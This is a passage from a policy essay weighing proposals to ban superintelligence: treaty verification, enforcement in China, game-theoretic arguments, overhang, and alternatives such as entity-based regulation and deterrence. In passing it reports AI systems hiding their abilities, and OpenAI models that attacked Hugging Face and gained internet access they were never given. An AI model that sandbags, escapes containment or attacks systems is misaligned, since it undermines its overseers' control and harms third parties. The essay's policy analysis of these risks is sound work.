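The IAEA checks that a country's declarations are correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts this approach to AI. A declaration is correct if the listed data centres are doing what their operators reported, and complete if no data centres are missing from the list.

Inspectors could check fairly well whether they had found all the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Aguirre's threshold is therefore at the edge of what agencies could find from outside, and MIRI's is far below it. To enforce MIRI's threshold, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and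 informants.

Correctness is harder to verify, because two training runs can look alike from outside the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. It assumes that algorithms will improve fast and that companies will learn to train large models across many small sites. If either assumption is too pessimistic, verification should be easier.

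Harack and colleagues doubt that new controls inside AI chips are the best place to start. Engineers would need several years to design them and get enough new chips into use. Rival governments would also struggle to confirm that the controls had no hidden purpose, because nobody can inspect an entire advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices attached to a data centre's network could be much simpler, and a focused effort might produce them in as little as several months.

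Such a device would compute a short code from the data passing through it. The code reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches the code. The operator would then take the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Software there would check the match, test whether the work broke any rules, and release only the result. Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes without a new device, so part of what Aguirre calls attested training exists today. Harack and colleagues say the network devices still need research into their cost and difficulty.

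In principle, an operator could avoid all this equipment by proving mathematically that a computation followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that this would multiply the computation by 500,000. At that rate, proving that a job of 10^22 FLOP was legal would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times Aguirre's cap.

Aaron Scher worked on several of these studies, so they are less independent than they look. He co-wrote the MIRI proposal and the study by Harack and colleagues, and he wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) with Lisa Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart warn that testing will take substantial time, and that better algorithms or dispersed training could make verification much harder. They want the work to start early.

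Gan gives another reason to start early. If chipmakers keep producing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9. Under that example's assumptions, the pause would fail before engineers finished the controls that take two to five years to develop. Governments could gain time by limiting chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, but they would gain more by paying for the network devices now, before they agree on a treaty.

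### Enforcing A Narrow Path in China

ControlAI's plan relies heavily on national regulators, who would be independent of politicians and able to shut down projects or even dissolve companies. Giftson's entry on models that hide their abilities came from a 2025 hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held with ControlAI. Another entrant asked how the plan would work in China and concluded that it misjudges the country's political system.

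Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and enforcement often comes in campaigns that follow political priorities. The entrant imagines a regulator that allows a little under-reporting on one training run, then a weak test on the next, until a lab is close to superintelligence. The proposed fix is to require competence and openness instead of independence. China's nuclear regulators, for example, work inside ministries that the Party leads, but they are technically capable and IAEA inspectors check their work.

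Local governments are another weak point, because officials advance by delivering growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A city with a famous AI lab might protect it in the same way. The entrant suggests relying on central inspectors and having the international agency offer local officials equipment and training. This help would be useful in itself and would let the agency's staff see what was happening without openly accusing anyone.

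Labs could also evade the rules on their own. They compete fiercely, and their internal oversight is often too weak to stop a profitable violation. Technical records of training would help, but data centre operators and chipmakers would have to cooperate. One suggestion is that the Party committees inside Chinese companies could enforce the rules if the Party took AI safety seriously. This might work, but it would make enforcement depend even more on what the leadership wanted.

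These are reasonable worries, although the evidence for them comes from other industries. The nuclear example also suggests that foreign inspectors can make up for much of what a domestic regulator lacks. The MIRI draft goes further and would put American inspectors in Chinese training facilities, where they could refuse a run that a local official wanted to protect. American regulators would face political pressure too. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

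Foreign inspectors can't help if a government decides to leave the treaty. A Narrow Path deals with this danger in Phase 1, after countries have passed their bans, which the entrant thinks is too late. China has reason to cooperate while it needs foreign chips, but will lose less by leaving once it can make its own. The entrant would add sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, such as access to advanced chips, senior posts at GUARD, and a share of the profits from safe AI.

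American policy is moving away from one of those rewards. The same defence bill is due to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington could then offer to lift the ban in exchange for inspections, but the ban also gives China another reason to develop its own chips, and the offer will be worth less once China has them.

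## Arguments for and against prohibiting superintelligence

A clearly worded ban that inspectors could enforce might still be a mistake. It could let a rival country win the race to superintelligence, delay cures, give too much power to the enforcers, or end in a sudden jump in what AI can do. Supporters of a ban have answers to these objections, some better than others. Some people who share their fears would still choose a different policy.

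### Losing the race to a rival

The usual objection in Washington is that a country that stops building superintelligence will lose to one that doesn't. On September 22, 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reports. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

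Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, rather than in ControlAI's sense, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His remark is therefore poor evidence that he wants to build something nobody can control. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If diplomats adopt his usage, a treaty against "superintelligence" will sound like a treaty against all AI.

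The United States and China have discussed AI safety without agreeing to limit what either may build. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that in September Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. They did agree to set up the safety channel. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the countries shared a risk but would keep competing.

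When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would not stop either country from training a superintelligence, even if both kept to it.

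Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, answers the rivalry objection in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, while a superintelligence could do all three. He argues that a country that built one would lose control to it, so no state would gain by getting there first. Aguirre makes the same case in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb their owners' power. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that an American race with China would only settle "which nation superintelligence gets first".

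The case for prohibition is very strong if nobody can control a superintelligence, but governments have to believe that nobody can. A US president who expects American engineers to keep control of one will think it worth building, and will worry that Chinese engineers might build it first.

### When holding back is rational

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines this problem in an essay on restraining AI development. He thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

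His example has two countries, yours and a rival. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you lead the world order. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise your rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two. You therefore have a strong reason to rush if your rival is rushing. But if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world order may not be worth that risk.

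Suppose a government scores extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 100, and scores a shared world halfway between a world it leads and one its rival leads. Rushing alone is then worth 50 points on average. Holding back together is worth more than that as long as the government gives a world led by its rival at least 12 points. Almost any government that prefers foreign domination to extinction should therefore hold back.

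The result changes if the danger is smaller. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% when you build first and 1% when neither side rushes. Holding back then makes sense only if you would give your rival's world about 92 points, which means you hardly care who wins. Two governments that feel the same way about each other could therefore make opposite decisions because their scientists disagree about the risk.

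Carlsmith accepts that a government unconvinced of the danger may rush ahead regardless of what others do, and in that case his model gives no reason to expect restraint. But he also warns that predictions of betrayal can be self-fulfilling, because if each side announces that the other is bound to cheat, neither has much reason to try cooperating.

### Going first

A ban in one country is riskier than a joint ban, though how much riskier depends on the country. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. Most of the leading companies are American, so Britain would give up a small part of the world's frontier research, mainly at Google DeepMind, whereas the United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought might last six months during a pause.

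Sanders and Casar's bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on an international ban, but the American pause would not wait for one. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home before there is an agreement abroad. They have a point, because an immediate pause would use up the American lead during the negotiations, and America could otherwise offer to give up that lead in exchange for inspections.

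Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, suggests putting pressure on foreign companies by having every country exclude from its market those that can't meet basic safety requirements. A Chinese or American developer that ignored the rules would lose customers in every country that adopted them. This could work well against a business, but it would do little against a secret military project, which has no customers.

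For national security, Aguirre would replace the race with an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. The American government would pay for security hardware on chips, methods of proving that an AI has features such as an off switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure. These tools would be valuable even if China cheated, because they would protect America from hacking by AI that was dangerous but not superintelligent. They would be much less reliable against a superintelligence, which might find a way in that nobody had thought to rule out.

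### Cures that would come later

One argument against prohibition is that superintelligence might cure diseases that people will otherwise die of. Aguirre replies that what he calls Tool AI can supply almost everything people want from AI. Tool AI lacks at least one of the three strengths he uses to define AGI (autonomy, generality and intelligence), or has firm guarantees that limit what it can do. Developers could also combine several tools into a larger system that is general and highly capable, and people could watch how the parts work together.

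He thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. The best AI for recognising speech or predicting the shapes of proteins is already narrow, and existing general models have many uses that nobody has tried. He argues that medicine already has millions of talented researchers and that they need better tools. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

Some scientific results from 2026 are consistent with his view. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. That system is a tool, since it reads scans and a doctor decides what to do.

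Other results fit it less well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, came from a general model, Anthropic's Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, the mathematician who guided it, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general models designing new proteins, a task previously done by specialised models. Specialised models helped choose the candidates, and about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. Anthropic also said that some 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours of searching DNA databases. A biologist who had worked on a similar finding told CNN that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

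Aguirre wrote in 2025 that physics doesn't need an AI physicist because it already has human ones. It is hard to say the same of mathematics after the Riemann proof. The systems behind these discoveries are general and expert, and some work with considerable independence, so they are close to the AGI he would prohibit. Tool AI can still deliver a lot, but stopping short of AGI seems to mean giving up more than it did when he wrote.

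Banning only superintelligence would sacrifice less, because none of these results needed it. The loss therefore depends on which systems the law bans. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but his bill's list of forbidden precursors would probably outlaw the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis and designed the proteins. The British draft would let companies keep selling those models unless the models threatened national security.

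### How much delay is worth

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Under the assumption most favorable to building superintelligence quickly, that it would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

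To be justified, a 20-year ban, the minimum in ControlAI's plan, would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points. Carlsmith's illustrative figures, in which waiting cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, would easily justify it. Someone who put the total risk at 5% could not justify a 20-year ban this way, but could justify one of nearly seven years if it eliminated the risk.

These figures use the assumptions least favorable to a ban. Superintelligence wouldn't end all death at once, and Tool AI would save some of the people who would otherwise die in the meantime. The figures also leave out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

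A ban on superintelligence would still leave governments to deal with the dangers of tool AI. Aguirre discusses the spread of knowledge that could help people make weapons, AI that impersonates people, job losses, and personalised manipulation. He thinks decent institutions could probably manage these dangers, but only while the tools remained about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. AI has already gone well past that level. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's (2026) transcript of the session, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

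### Power for the enforcers

Whoever enforces a ban gains power over everybody else who wants to build AI. An agency that can switch off data centres could use that power against a company or country it disliked. The MIRI treaty would also have governments track researchers. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries most about this concentration of power and about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian states. He doubts that an international body with the powers of a world government would be desirable even if it made AI safer.

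A ban can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, OpenAI would still have GPT-6 Astra, but no newcomer could legally build a model to match it without special permission. Aguirre's higher cap is fairer in this respect, because a newcomer with enough money could train a model as large as any on the market.

A prohibition may need exemptions for research, because researchers need time to learn how to control advanced AI and may need advanced AI to study. Somebody must then decide who is allowed to work on it. ControlAI's plan would allow this work at an international laboratory, GUARD, whose staff would have access to more powerful systems than anyone else. The British draft avoids that choice by exempting nobody, including the government, but researchers would then have no legal way to study the systems they needed to understand.

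Aguirre replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than a ban would. He argues that superintelligence would replace whole groups of people, so power would go to the company or government that controlled it, or to the AI itself if nobody did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic share some of this fear. According to Borenstein and Peltz, both told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold the power of AI.

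The reply is strong if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is 50 years away, the enforcers would hold their power for decades before the ban prevented anything. People who expect slow progress therefore have good reason to dislike a ban even if they think superintelligence would be a disaster.

Aguirre suggests spreading power among everyone else through publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose writing and other work trained the models, and a government fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. He would also give everyone an AI assistant legally required to put its user's interests first. He is sceptical of another popular remedy, releasing models for anyone to download, because users can strip out the safeguards and because free operating systems did not end the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. These ideas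 would do more to spread the wealth from AI than to restrain an enforcement agency. To restrain the agency, a treaty would need other protections, such as a court that could overrule the agency and a rule preventing any single country from ordering a shutdown.

Carlsmith also considers the least centralised form of restraint, in which a company that is ahead slows down on its own and spends the time on safety. This requires no enforcement, so nobody gains new powers. But it works only while the company stays ahead, and competitors that keep racing may catch up within months.

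### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Carlsmith shares Larsen and colleagues' worry about overhang, the unused progress that builds up during a ban. Developers who used it all at once could harm a society that had not adapted.

The jump could be large. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, and Aguirre puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued through a two-year ban but developers could use neither until it ended, they would then have 25 times the compute and algorithms 6.25 times as efficient, which is equivalent to about 156 times as much compute. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times as much compute as the original GPT-4, although it also benefited from better algorithms.

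The true figure would probably be lower, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train bigger models. It would also depend on the kind of ban. Under Aguirre's cap, mostly hardware would build up. Under ControlAI's ban on capabilities, algorithms would build up too, because developers could not use them to reach the banned capabilities. The MIRI draft limits the build-up most, by also restricting research and chip production, but this requires the most intrusive controls.

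A planned ending would solve much of the problem. An agency could raise Aguirre's cap fivefold each year, the rate at which training compute was already growing, and stop raising it if a new model proved dangerous. The jump is a serious danger mainly if the ban collapses, because everyone would then start large training runs at once, fearing that others had already begun. Countries should therefore agree on how to end a ban before they start one.

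A ban would also give people time to adapt by learning to use existing AI, rewriting laws and repairing software. They might then handle a sudden jump in AI capabilities in 2030 better than a smaller one today. However, they might not use the time well. Carlsmith supports restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint, since a pause is worth little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

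### Regulating companies instead

Critics of a ban have proposed several other policies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. The rules would apply to a company if, for example, it spent $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators could then examine everything the company did, including its security, experiments and use of unreleased models.

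Regulating whole companies based on their spending would avoid some of the two plans' problems, because nobody would have to trace the compute behind each model or decide whether a team of agents is one system. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI released them, and a regulator responsible for the whole company would have had reason to examine how OpenAI was testing them. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method. And although the rules would make companies more careful about how they built superintelligence, they would not forbid building it.

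Congress is considering similar measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
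- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models did to others without being told to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grew.

A government that can block any dangerous model could block every superintelligence, so these laws might have the same effect as a ban if officials applied them carefully. But a less careful official could approve a superintelligence because its developer was persuasive or China was close behind, whereas under a ban Congress would have to change the law first. Approval before release is also too late for a system that is dangerous while its developer is testing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving this, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. On METR's recent trend, the length of software task that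 AI can handle would double five times in that period.

### Resilience, deterrence and a conditional treaty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea behind a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. They distinguish intelligence from power and think people can limit the power they give to AI. They oppose non-proliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, because it is hard to enforce and makes society depend on a few companies. They prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences so that no single failure is a catastrophe. For example, email providers can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

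Governments should do much of this whether or not they ban anything. Resilience works well against harms that happen often and leave time to recover, such as fraud and most hacking. But it does little to address Browne's fear of a single failure that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such a failure is very unlikely, because no company or government has to give an AI that much power. The containment failures of 2026 somewhat weaken this argument, since OpenAI's models gained internet access that OpenAI never chose to give them.

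Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country that knew its rivals would wreck the project would have little reason to begin it.

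Deterrence can work without a treaty or trust, but it still requires an understanding of which projects are provocative enough to attack, so the problem of definition remains. It could also lead to war if a government mistook an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project. Deterrence would work better as a backup to an agreement. Carlsmith mentions one way to combine them, in which countries cooperate to build data centres to be easy to attack, in case the agreement breaks down.

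Governments could also agree now on a treaty whose strictest limits apply later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes such a treaty and leaves the decision to pause to AI safety institutes. Carlsmith likewise wants governments to "build the brakes", so that they can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. Governments might sign such a treaty more readily than a ban, because those that doubt the danger would expect never to have to stop. But the evidence might come too late, or the institutes might disagree about it.

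A treaty can also be written to take effect only after certain countries join. That would protect the first countries to sign, since none would have to stop before its rivals did. The risk is that the treaty never takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by 44 named countries, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it still isn't in force. A treaty on superintelligence should require ratification only by the countries that could build superintelligence.

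### Who supports a ban

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers, a small minority of Parliament, signed a letter in September asking Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing".

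The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. In February, Lord Leong, a government spokesman in the House of Lords, had promised to legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation (Hansard, 2026). He pointed out that the AI Security Institute was testing models against red lines such as self-replication and deception. But Browne notes that companies take part in those tests voluntarily, so crossing a red line doesn't break any law.

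By the end of November the government sounded much more worried. The institute wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though this remained highly uncertain. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called AI that could build itself without human control a "dangerous tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries that would require human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good.

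The compact doesn't mention a ban, but its first principle, taken literally, would forbid governments to allow a system that nobody knew how to control. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it. Burnham and Sobel disagree partly about whether to write the principle into criminal law before other countries agree to it.

Opinion in America is just as divided, including among people who take the danger seriously. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the race. Congressman Ro Khanna also asked for an agreement with China, on basic inspections and safety standards. Aguirre himself asked governments in September for licensing, liability and a halt to the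 most dangerous capabilities, in particular self-improving AI, but didn't mention his compute cap.

The AI companies want governments to act but have asked for less than a ban. At the UN Security Council, Anthropic's Amodei called for countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. OpenAI's Altman asked for international standards and fast reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both said they would slow down if they saw a threat, and Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. ABC News also reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

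PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators suspect the companies want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own regulation. That suspicion may be correct, but a company can have selfish reasons for giving a true warning. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that the executives were right to say they could not be left to prevent a disaster. The companies' self-interest is a better reason to keep them from writing the rules than to ignore their warnings.

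### What the public thinks

Polls that ask directly about superintelligence find that most respondents want to stop it, at least for now. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

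YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025. Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reports that 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Slightly more, 63%, wanted to ban AI that can make itself smarter, and a still larger share wanted to ban AI that can escape its environment.

Campaigners for restrictions paid for both polls, and the American figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe. Most people have thought little about the subject, so their answers may change with the wording of the question. The polls don't measure how many would still support a ban if China refused to join or if the ban delayed a cure for cancer. They do show that the idea is much more popular with the public than with either government. Both polls were taken before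 the escapes of 2026, which probably increased support.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this debate is about facts, most importantly whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If engineers learned how, Browne's reply to the rivalry objection would fail, and so would most of the safety case for a ban. Better evidence that they can't would strengthen both and might persuade a government that currently wants to race. People also disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive, how much medicine can achieve without it, and whether China would keep an agreement. Researchers can make progress on all of these questions, though perhaps not before governments have to decide.

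Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people who agree that a 20-year ban would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points may still disagree about whether to support it, because one counts only people alive today and the other also counts future generations. A government's choice to race also depends on how much worse it thinks a world led by its rival would be. And some people would accept more danger from AI rather than give any agency the power to switch off the world's computers.

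Another dispute about values concerns when the state may step in. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the American bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Carlsmith thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should first have to prove it safe, at least as thoroughly as airlines and nuclear plants do now. Schlangen's principle works for most products, because courts can compensate victims and companies learn from their mistakes. It works badly if the first serious mistake could kill everyone, so even this dispute depends partly on how likely such a mistake is.

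Finally, some people would not want superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe, because it would leave humans with nothing important to do, though others would welcome that.
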